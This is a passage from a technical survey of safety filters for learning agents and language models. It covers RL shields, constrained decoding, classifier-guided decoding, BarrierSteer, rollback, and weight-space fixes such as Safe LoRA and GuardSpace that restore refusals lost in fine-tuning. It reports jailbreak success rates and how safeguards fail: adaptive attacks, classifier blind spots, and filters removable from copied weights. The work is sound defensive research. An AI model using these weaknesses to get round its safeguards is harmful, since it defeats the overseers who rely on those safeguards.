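They then treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes an action a and the environment responds to φ(s, a). Every proposal in this filtered decision process has a safe result, so an ordinary learning algorithm can explore it freely. The theorem is that an optimal policy for the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. It assumes that the agent starts inside Ω*, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

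For the proof, let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted. In each state,

max over all proposals a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions a of Q(s, a).

The left side can't be larger, because the filter only outputs safe actions, and it can't be smaller, because the agent can get any safe action by proposing it. The filtered problem and the original safe problem therefore satisfy the same equation for the best achievable value. With discounting, that equation has only one solution.

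Suppose the drone is in column 3, where flying straight is worth 10 and moving left is worth 4. If the agent proposes moving right, which is unsafe, the filter may substitute either of the other two actions. Whichever one the filter would substitute, the agent can still get 10 by proposing to fly straight. So the theorem requires the filter to leave safe proposals alone, but it still holds if the filter replaces unsafe ones with any safe action, even the most distant one.

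The replacement can still affect how fast the agent learns, for instance through action aliasing, where many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action. The replacement matters more when the proposer doesn't adapt to the filter, as with a human pilot or a policy that has finished training. The theorem also requires the filter to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, some with shields and some without. When they removed the shields, the agents trained with shields behaved less safely in most experiments than those trained without.

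A more demanding assumption is that the designer knows Ω*. If the filter uses a smaller set, the same argument shows only that the agent finds the best policy inside that set. If the filter wrongly blocks flying straight in column 3, the drone's best value drops from 10 to 4, however long it trains. If the set is too large, the safety guarantee also fails. Barrier filters also tend to violate the second condition, because they start to slow a vehicle while its proposals are still safe.

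Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe learning. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it has to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. Exact methods for computing Ω* handle about six continuous variables, while these tasks have 40 or more, so the team trained a fallback policy to avoid collisions and used it in two approximate filters. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the proposal if the car comes to a stop safely. The value filter uses a neural network's estimate of safety. Neither filter is a projection, because both replace a rejected proposal with the fallback's action instead of the closest safe action.

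With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task (100,000 steps per run for Goal and 150,000 for Circle). With the value filter, it had some violations, but fewer than under either of two standard methods without a filter. On both tasks, the filtered agents ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter earned clearly more reward than the others and learned faster, probably because unfiltered agents often hit the wall while trying to drive fast.

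These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it directly. The rollout filter accepts only actions from which its own fallback can recover, so it may block other safe actions. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the two million simulated steps used to train the fallback.

### Permitting a small risk

A worst-case shield blocks every action that could end badly, however unlikely that is. If a sensor can fail at any moment, there may be no action left to permit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed shields that take probabilities into account. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a toolkit that computes such shields and connects them to standard learning software. It defines the risk of an action as

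risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from there. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If the chance of a one-column gust is 5%, moving right in column 3 has a risk of 0.05, so a shield with δ = 0.05 permits it and one with δ = 0.03 does not.

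If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits those with the lowest risk. The user can have the shield replace a blocked action with the least risky action, a fixed action such as braking, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. The last option stays close to the agent's preferences without measuring distance between actions.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on an agent crossing tiles next to lava, where it had a 10% chance of slipping. With δ at 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned a high reward early and had only a few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another test, with δ = 0, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield treated it as an opponent that might make any move. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.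 In both tests the software generated the shield's model from the environment itself, so the results don't show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

A threshold of zero can reduce reward. In an experiment from the overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a drone delivers a package in wind that has a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. With a threshold of zero over the next 20 steps, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew through a gap between buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. These two agents learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one with a threshold of zero.

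The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can exceed it. The calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on, but the shield permits the same risk again at that step. If an action has a 10% risk each time and δ = 0.1, an agent that takes it four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by adding the remaining risk allowance to the state. The average allowance over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, may not exceed the current one, and a failure state must have an allowance of 1. If the current allowance is 0.1, an action with a 10% chance of failure uses all of it (0.1 × 1), so an agent that survives cannot take such an action again. The paper proves that the total risk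 stays within the limit and that the best policy within the limit can be approximated as closely as desired.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* favours the threshold for each decision, partly because shields that track past risks restrict an agent even when those risks turned out well. But it acknowledges that this threshold can miss the overall safety target.

All of these calculations need the transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields that hold for a range of possible probabilities, while *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent gathers data. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates risk.

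## The smallest correction in text generation: masking tokens and steering

A language model only supplies probabilities for the next token. The software around it draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A filter can act on the probabilities before the software draws a token.

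Constrained decoding is such a filter for formal rules, usually a grammar that defines valid programs, database queries or data records. Its basic step, called masking, removes the invalid tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If p is the model's distribution and Z is the feasible mass (the total probability of the permitted tokens), a permitted token v gets the probability q(v) = p(v)/Z.

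Masking is the KL projection onto the permitted distributions because, as described earlier, every permitted distribution r satisfies

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + log(1/Z).

The last term, −log Z, measures how much masking changes the model's distribution. With logarithms to base 2, it is one bit when the feasible mass is 1/2 and three bits when it is 1/8. The number of forbidden tokens doesn't matter, so a rule that forbids 99% of the vocabulary changes the distribution very little if the model was very unlikely to use those tokens.

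A small correction also limits how much less useful the text can become for its purpose. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* applies Pinsker's inequality to show that a projection with a KL divergence of D nats from the original distribution changes the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 by at most √(D/2). This limit is about 10 percentage points when the feasible mass is 98%, but about 78 points when it is 30%, which is too loose to guarantee much.

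### Why the smallest steps can add up to a large change

Reddy and colleagues show that the divergence between the masked and the original distribution over whole texts is the expected sum of log(1/Z) over all steps. Masking minimises each term given the text so far, but it doesn't minimise the sum, because an early choice affects how large the later terms are.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, but a string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model gives all 32 possible strings the same probability. Both first digits are permitted, so masking doesn't change the first step, and the model picks 0 half the time. Masking then forces the other four digits to be 0, so the model produces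 00000 with probability 1/2. If we instead restrict the model's distribution to the valid strings and rescale it, each valid string has probability 1/17.

This exact restricted distribution is also a KL projection, by the same proof with whole strings in place of tokens. The valid strings have a total probability of 17/32, so its KL divergence from the original distribution is log₂(32/17), or about 0.91 bits. Masking leaves the first digit's probabilities unchanged, but half of its strings then contain four forced zeros, each of which adds one bit, so its expected divergence is 2 bits. The exact distribution changes the first digit's probabilities, which adds about 0.68 bits but makes strings with forced zeros rare.

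To get the exact distribution one token at a time, a filter would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely after that token, would produce a valid text. After a first digit of 0 that chance is 1/16, and after a 1 it is 1, which gives the correct ratio of 1 to 16. Masking treats every nonzero chance as 1. For realistic grammars, nobody can compute these chances exactly, because that requires summing over every possible continuation.

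Masking gives each valid text its original probability divided by the product of the feasible masses at each step. It therefore favours texts that pass through steps where most of the model's preferred tokens are forbidden. If the product is the same for every valid text, masking is exact. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any total probability of valid texts, there is a model and rule for which masking diverges from the exact distribution by at least an amount proportional to the logarithm of one over that total. The paper calls the bias universal, but the theorem shows only that bad cases can occur, and many rules will do less harm.

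The effect can be large in practice. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a call to the programming library PyTorch that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely completion was `matrix_rank`, at 57.44%, but the installed version no longer had that function. The second most likely, `linalg.matrix_rank`, had 19.21% and was both valid and correct. `matrix_power`, which does something else, had 0.20%. Under masking, `matrix_power` became the most likely, at 57.70%. The mask permitted the opening `matrix` because other valid names start with it, and by the time it blocked `rank`, the model could no longer choose `linalg`.

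Even the exact distribution preserves only the model's preferences among valid texts. Reddy and colleagues asked for the solution of 3(2x − 1) = 81 as a single field in a JSON record. Masking produced 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. A model that needs to write out its working may also prefer a wrong answer under the exact distribution, because no valid text has room for the working. (Letting the model write a free draft first helps with this.)

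### Sampling from the exact restricted distribution

The simplest exact method is to let the model write freely and throw away invalid texts, but this is slow when valid texts are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to follow a detailed grammar when writing test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 samples were valid.

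Kanghee Park and colleagues studied this problem in 2024, calling it grammar-aligned decoding. Their method, ASAp, starts by assuming that every unexplored continuation is valid, then lowers its estimates of the chance of reaching a valid string as its samples run into forbidden tokens. With the five-digit strings, one sample of 00000 is enough to bring the estimate for an opening 0 down to the correct 1/16. Real grammars have far more branches. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and that its early estimates can be badly skewed. On the SQLite problem, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the exact distribution than masked samples were.

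Ye and colleagues generate a text with masking and accept it with a probability equal to the product of its feasible masses. For 00000 that product is 1/16, and for the other strings it is 1. Masking proposes 00000 sixteen times as often as any other string, so all 17 are equally likely to be accepted as the final output. The expected number of attempts is one over the total probability of valid texts, the same as for throwing away invalid texts. The advantage is that the user can limit the number of attempts. When the limit is reached, the method picks from a fresh batch of valid candidates, weighted by their products, which introduces a small bias.

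Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain, a sequence of random revisions. They start with a masked sample, cut it at a random point and regenerate the rest with masking. The probability that the new version replaces the old one depends on how likely each version is under the model and how likely masking was to produce it. Every version is valid, and the distribution gets steadily closer to the exact one. After ten revisions, the measured divergence was 2 to 5 times lower than for masking, depending on how they chose the cutting point. They also used the samples to start a fuzzer, a program that searches for bugs by feeding software many varied inputs. For SQLite, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the code's branches, compared with 28.3% when it started from masked samples. The method needs up to ten extra rounds of generation per sample, and with only two revisions the coverage was about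 the same as for masking. The variant with the best coverage was not the one closest to the exact distribution, so closeness isn't a perfect guide to usefulness.

AdapTrack backtracks during generation. When it finds that much of the model's preferred continuation is forbidden, it lowers its estimate for the earlier tokens and decides at random whether to keep them. In the PyTorch example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the method almost always returns to the start and picks another token. With the five-digit strings, it picks an opening 0 half the time and then keeps it through the four forced digits with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17, which gives an overall probability of exactly 1/17.

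Li and colleagues tested it on 419 TensorFlow functions whose names had changed between versions. With the newer names required, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B got 7% right on its first attempt without a filter, 18% with masking and 55% with AdapTrack. They built that test to provoke the problem. On 1,000 files of real code that used the same functions, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. On HumanEval, a general programming benchmark, AdapTrack solved 69% of problems and masking 64%. Backtracking wastes some of the tokens it generates, and the method needs to know which next tokens are valid at every step. For the general programming tests this was too slow, so Li and colleagues checked only the likeliest tokens. (In a few cases the model did better with no filter at all, because the type checker they used also rejects some correct programs.)

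Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by learning the correction in advance. Grammar software tracks the text's position in the grammar, such as which brackets are open and which keyword is half finished. Their tool, SHIM, uses this information and the candidate token to predict the chance that the finished text will be valid, then multiplies the token's masked probability by that chance. It learns from 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar, and fitting takes at most five minutes. On 12 of 14 grammars for small logical formulas, SHIM's simpler version was closer than masking to the exact distribution. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking was closest on one.

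SHIM is still an approximation because it treats all texts at the same point in the grammar alike. More computing time doesn't bring it closer to the exact distribution. Özgü and colleagues also measure divergence in the opposite direction, from the exact distribution to the method's. Their results can therefore be used to rank the methods, but not to measure the size of the correction.

### When a classifier stands in for the rule

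A grammar settles whether a partial text can still become valid. No such test exists for harmful content, so designers train a classifier and treat its score as the boundary of the safe set. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, combine such a score with the barrier condition from control engineering. Let h be a score that is nonnegative for acceptable text. Their filter, CBF-LLM, permits a token only if

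h(text with the token) ≥ γ h(text so far),

where γ is between 0 and 1, and then rescales the permitted probabilities as in constrained decoding. If the score is 0.8 and γ = 0.4, the next token may not bring it below 0.32. With γ = 0 the score only has to stay nonnegative, and with γ = 1 it may never fall. As long as some token satisfies the condition, a score that starts at or above zero stays there, which is the text version of forward invariance.

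They tested tone instead of harm. Llama 3 8B continued 50 openings from Reddit posts, chosen because the model's unfiltered continuations of them were not positive. A sentiment classifier provided h, and another language model then rated the results from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Positivity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
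| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Most of the settings gave nearly the same results. A plain threshold (γ = 0) was about as good as a gradual limit on how fast the score may fall, so this test gives little reason to prefer the barrier condition. Only γ = 1 made the text much more positive, and one of its continuations ended in a string of cheerful hashtags.

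The guarantee covers the classifier's score, and the classifier may misjudge the text. It was trained on complete texts, but the filter applies it to fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue note that the filter can also block a sentence that begins with a criticism and ends with a compliment. Checking several tokens at a time reduces this problem but takes longer.

A score that predicts how the text will end deals with the problem more directly. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a partial text as the probability that the finished text will be safe if the model continues by itself. Exact sampling for a grammar multiplies token probabilities by the same quantity. The paper's filter instead forbids every token that would bring the value below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which is again the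 smallest change in KL divergence that satisfies the threshold.

If the filter used the true value, the finished text would be safe with probability at least c, provided some token always passes. If the model is also safe 90% of the time on every prompt, the filter would interfere with at most c/(1 − c) × 1/9 of the texts that would have been safe anyway. This bound is 11% for c = 0.5, but it is uninformative for c = 0.9, where it reaches 100%.

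In practice, a small neural network estimates the value, and both guarantees may fail. Einbinder and colleagues restore the second by choosing the threshold on a set of texts known to be safe, so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them. This calibration does not restore the first guarantee, because a harmful text that the network scores highly still gets through. The practical version also tries only a limited number of tokens, and if all fail, it uses the one with the highest score.

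On three datasets of sensitive prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. A method that shifts all probabilities towards higher values reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. The settings allowed the filter to interfere with up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe texts respectively, so it was less selective than the paper's title suggests. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the test can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the filter share.

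Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimates. With a hard threshold, errors matter only if they move a token across it, and with noise as large as the estimates' own variation, the filter still produced 92.5%, 85% and 89% harmless answers. But attackers look for prompts on which a classifier is consistently wrong, and random noise doesn't reproduce such consistent errors.

### Correcting the model's internal state

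Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply the correction before the model computes its token probabilities. At each token, a language model produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent the text so far. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks to tell hidden states of safe answers from those of unsafe ones. The result is a score b(s) for a hidden state s, nonnegative where the networks classify the state as safe. If the score is negative, the method replaces the latest change in the hidden state, w, with the closest change u that satisfies

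∇b·u ≥ −αb.

This is the barrier condition for a system in which the filter controls the whole motion, and the half-space formula solves it directly. The correction took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token. An earlier method, which searched for the nearest safe state step by step, took 191 milliseconds. When there are several scores, such as one for each type of harm, BarrierSteer combines them into a smooth version of their minimum.

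"Smallest" now refers to Euclidean distance between hidden states. A small change to the hidden state can change the token probabilities a lot or hardly at all, so the method doesn't minimise the change to the text in the sense that masking does at each step.

Tran and colleagues tested four small models, all released in 2023 or 2024, on harmful requests held out of the training data. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The first column averages results over nine types of adversarial prompt that were also used for training data. The second column is for an attack that adapts to the defended model and was not used in training.

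| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Refuses harmless prompts | Solves school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28 → 32 | 74 → 74 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20 → 21 | 64 → 63 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 42 → 43 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 28 → 29 | 25 → 13 |

The low numbers in the first column are partly due to attacks that the classifier had already been exposed to. Against the adaptive attack, protection ranged from nearly complete to weak, and for Gemma it also varied widely between training runs. Qwen's mathematics score fell by half, although Tran and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as preserved. The size of the correction probably doesn't explain the drop, since the score was just as low with α ten times smaller, and three other steering methods lowered it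 by a similar amount.

A larger α makes the correction stronger here, whereas in the vehicle example it delayed the filter. This is because the filter acts only when b is already negative, and α then sets how fast the score has to recover. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen reduced the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%. But at α = 1 the model refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 56% to 38%.

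Under the theorem behind BarrierSteer, each correction satisfies the barrier condition for the learned score if the score is smooth and a straight-line approximation describes the hidden state's next step well. With α = 0.01, the setting in the table, the condition requires a negative score to move only about 1% closer to zero with each token. A long passage could therefore satisfy the condition without ever entering the learned safe set. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee also depends on the learned score capturing what people mean by safe. The training data label every token of a harmful answer as unsafe, including those in a harmless opening sentence.

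### Going back after a bad start

Masking and steering change the next step but leave the earlier text in place. If that text already leads towards a harmful answer, the smallest correction to the next token may only postpone the problem, as with an opening `matrix` in the PyTorch example. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a guard model, which monitors the text as it appears, with rollback, which deletes the latest part so that the model can generate it again.

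*RBCBF* (ICML 2026) adds a barrier method. It treats a harmful answer as the result of risk that builds up over many tokens, and uses this to decide how far to roll back. It then corrects the token probabilities under several rules at once so that the new attempt doesn't end the same way. In tests with adversarial prompts, it produced fewer harmful answers than earlier rollback methods, and violations recurred much less often. Its risk estimate is also learned, so a harmful passage scored as low-risk would not trigger a rollback. Rollback also works only while nobody has read or used the text, so an agent that has already sent an email needs a recovery policy instead.

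Developers can also train the model to backtrack by itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), adversarial prompts succeeded against such a model 1% of the time, compared with 22% for a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. Blocking the tokens that signal backtracking raised the rate to 18%, so most of the protection came from the ability to undo a bad start. Blocking them only in the middle of an answer raised it to 7%.

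## The smallest correction in model weights: edits and projected fine-tuning updates

A correction to the weights becomes part of the model, unlike a masking filter, which has to run on every token and can be switched off by anyone with a copy of the model. The usual reason to make such a correction is that fine-tuning can damage safety training. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, on Alpaca, a collection of about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse rose from 3% to 87%. A good repair would restore the refusals and preserve the model's other abilities, including what it has just learned. More safety training might do this, but it takes data and computing time, so researchers have looked for small changes they can calculate directly from the weights.

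### The smallest edit to one matrix

Most of a model's weights are in matrices. A matrix W turns an input k, which is a list of numbers, into the output Wk. Suppose we want the output for this one input to be v, and we want to change W as little as possible. The change ΔW must satisfy ΔW k = v − Wk. This fixes the product of each row of ΔW with k, and the shortest row with a given product points along k, as in the half-space formula. Stacking the rows gives

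ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ/||k||².

Any other solution adds something perpendicular to k to the rows, which makes the change larger without affecting the output for k.

Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let k = (3, 4) and v = 0. Then v − Wk = (−3, −4) and ||k||² = 25, so ΔW has rows (−0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, −0.64). The edited matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It sends (3, 4) to zero and leaves the perpendicular input (4, −3) unchanged. Inputs in other directions change partly. For example, (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48).

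These side effects matter more for inputs that the model often sees. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over typical inputs x. The edit that changes typical outputs least, in mean square, is

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

Suppose the two input numbers are uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1 for the first and 16 for the second, so that the second is typically about four times as large. The weighted edit then has rows (−0.9, −0.075) and (−1.2, −0.1). Its effect on k comes almost entirely from the first number, because a 3 is unusual there while a 4 in second place is ordinary. The weighted edit changes the weights more than the unweighted edit does, with a Frobenius norm of about 1.5 instead of 1, but it changes typical outputs less, by about 1.6 instead of 3.3.

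*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which changes a single fact with an edit of this kind. ROME treats a layer as a memory in which k stands for a subject and v for the information retrieved about it. It uses the weighted version and, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), estimates C by sampling tokens from representative text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the method to a different type of language model, for instance to change an answer from France, which is correct, to England.

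A later method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes it as a least-squares problem, in which one group of terms preserves the old associations and another makes the new keys retrieve the new values. If K lists the new inputs, M lists the desired outputs and C is now a sum over the stored inputs, the solution is

ΔW = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

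MEMIT can miss a target slightly when hitting it exactly would disturb too much else. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that C can't be computed exactly, because nobody knows which inputs a layer has stored associations for. Editing one layer changes what later layers receive, so MEMIT recalculates the remaining edits after each layer.

All these edits need a specific input and a desired output. Refusing harmful requests involves countless inputs, so methods that protect safety training instead define a set of acceptable updates and move the fine-tuning update into it.

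### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA's safe directions come from V, the chat model's weights in a layer minus the base model's. The exact version builds the projector

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and replaces the update D with PD, which keeps only the part whose columns are combinations of V's columns. There is a problem with this formula. If V is square and VᵀV has an inverse, P is the identity matrix, and every update passes unchanged. The attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues corrected in Llama-2-7B are square, so any restriction presumably comes from rounding or from how the software treats directions in which V is close to zero.

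Safe LoRA mostly uses a version that replaces P with VVᵀ/||V||, which takes less than a hundredth of a second to compute instead of about two seconds. This formula is not a projection. If V is diagonal with entries 0.3 and 0.4, the exact projector leaves the update unchanged, while the faster formula multiplies its first row by 0.18 and its second by 0.32. If V were ten times as large, the faster formula would enlarge the update. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come from shrinking the fine-tuning update.

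Safe LoRA projects a layer's update onto a subspace only if the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is below a threshold τ. With an exact projector, this similarity equals the fraction of the update's length that remains after projection. At τ = 0.35, an update that would keep 36% of its length is left unchanged, while one that would keep 34% is projected. The smallest correction that would make the second update pass the test would barely change it, but Safe LoRA moves it all the way into the subspace, removing 66% of its length.

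The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat without and with Safe LoRA. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 and chat quality from 1 to 10.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness | Harmful requests not refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 → 1.06 | 96% → 3% | Chat quality 4.5 → 6.3 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 → 1.30 | 45% → 9% | Summary score 51% → 50% |
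| Alpaca | 2.25 → 1.09 | 87% → 7% | Chat quality 5.1 → 5.6 |

In the first row, the corrected model scores almost the same as the original model on all three measures, but discarding the update would have achieved that too. The summaries are better evidence that the correction preserves the benefit of fine-tuning, because the original model scored only 34% on them and the corrected model kept nearly all of the improvement. Hsu and colleagues got this result by correcting about 11% of the layers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed corrections to about 35% of its layers, and on the same mixture the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell only from 21% to 10%.

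### Shrinking or replacing the suspect part

Projection deletes everything outside the subspace, including useful learning. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink that part instead. They take the main directions of V on both the input and the output side and split the update into four blocks. One block lies in the subspace on both sides, two lie in it on one side only, and one lies outside it on both. The corrected update D minimises

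½||D − D₀||² + ½ Σ λ_b||D_b||²,

where D₀ is the original update and the sum runs over the three blocks that are not fully inside. Setting the derivative to zero gives D_b = D₀_b/(1 + λ_b) for each of them. The fully aligned block stays as it is. Ordinary projection is the limit in which the penalties λ_b become infinite.

Each penalty λ_b is calculated from the update itself, as the block's squared size divided by a reference value. The reference value is the squared size of the aligned block plus 5% of the total. Suppose the aligned block has 15% of the total squared size and the others have 10%, 15% and 60%. The reference value is then 20% of the total, so the penalties on the other blocks are 0.5, 0.75 and 3, and those blocks keep 67%, 57% and 25% of their length. No block can lose more than about 95% of its length. A harmful component that is small compared with the aligned part is barely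 reduced, so the design relies on harm making up a large share of what lies outside the subspace.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. They measured usefulness on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, and counted an attack as successful when a model replied to a harmful request from the AdvBench collection without a recognisable refusal.

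| Model and method | IFEval | Attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no correction | 83.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, before fine-tuning | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, no correction | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Safe LoRA | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, CSULoRA | 85.8% | 1.4% |

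Safe LoRA did not improve safety on Llama but nearly matched CSULoRA on Gemma. It ran with its default threshold of 0.5, and a threshold that suits one model may miss the important layers of another. CSULoRA has no threshold and adjusts every layer. No method in the comparison simply shrank the whole update by a fixed amount, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the subspace.

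*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) keeps Safe LoRA's similarity test but changes what happens to the layers that fail it. It first trains a second LoRA update on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then replaces the fine-tuning update in each failing layer with a weighted average of the two. The correction therefore moves towards a known safe update instead of the nearest point in a subspace. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, followed by the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

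| Model | No correction | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.4%, 27.8% | 26.2%, 10.2% | 27.0%, 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2%, 28.3% | 77.9%, 15.1% | 78.5%, 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 70.1%, 25.3% | 74.4%, 22.3% | 72.9%, 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0%, 22.1% | 78.1%, 19.4% | 78.4%, 10.1% |

SafeMERGE was safer on all four models, with little or no loss of accuracy. It also relied on supplied examples of safe answers, which Safe LoRA does not have. Three of the four merged models gave fewer unsafe answers than the original chat models, so the method adds new safety training as well as restoring the old. Djuhera and colleagues did not test prompts written to get around refusals.

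### Keeping the response to harmful prompts fixed

Null-space methods define the safe set by the update's effect on particular inputs, so they don't need a base model. In the 2×2 example, the edited matrix was I − kkᵀ/||k||², which removes the part of any input along k. If we multiply a fine-tuning update by this matrix on the right, the new update has no effect on k. For a list of harmful inputs, the corresponding matrix removes every direction they span. Multiplying the update by that matrix gives the update closest to the original, in Frobenius norm, that leaves the layer's outputs on all those inputs unchanged.

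*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this projector in a method called GuardSpace. The method applies the projector throughout fine-tuning, so the model can learn its new task within the restriction. It also initializes the LoRA update from parts of the original weights that contribute little on harmful prompts. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples mixed in, it gave unsafe answers to 56% of unseen malicious prompts with ordinary LoRA, 36% with Safe LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace. GuardSpace also had the highest accuracy, at 28%. Its rate of unsafe answers rose to 52% without the projector but only to 5.2% without the special initialization, so nearly all the protection came from the projector. On Gemma-2-9B, GuardSpace reduced unsafe answers from 50% to 2.8%, but its accuracy was 70%, compared with 77% for Safe LoRA.

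If every layer's outputs on a sampled prompt stay the same, the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer are guaranteed to stay the same too. This exact guarantee doesn't cover later tokens or other prompts, although in these tests the effect carried over to new prompts. The effect depended on having enough samples. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, compared with 4% to 6% with more than 220.

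More samples also leave less room for learning. A layer input in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a few hundred prompts with varied tokens could span every direction and leave none free for fine-tuning. A practical version then has to treat barely used directions as free, which makes the guarantee approximate.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and SafeMERGE's similarity test all use the difference between two checkpoints, V, as a guide to safety. But chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so V contains much more than refusals. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call their subspace "only a proxy" and offer no formal guarantee of safe behaviour.

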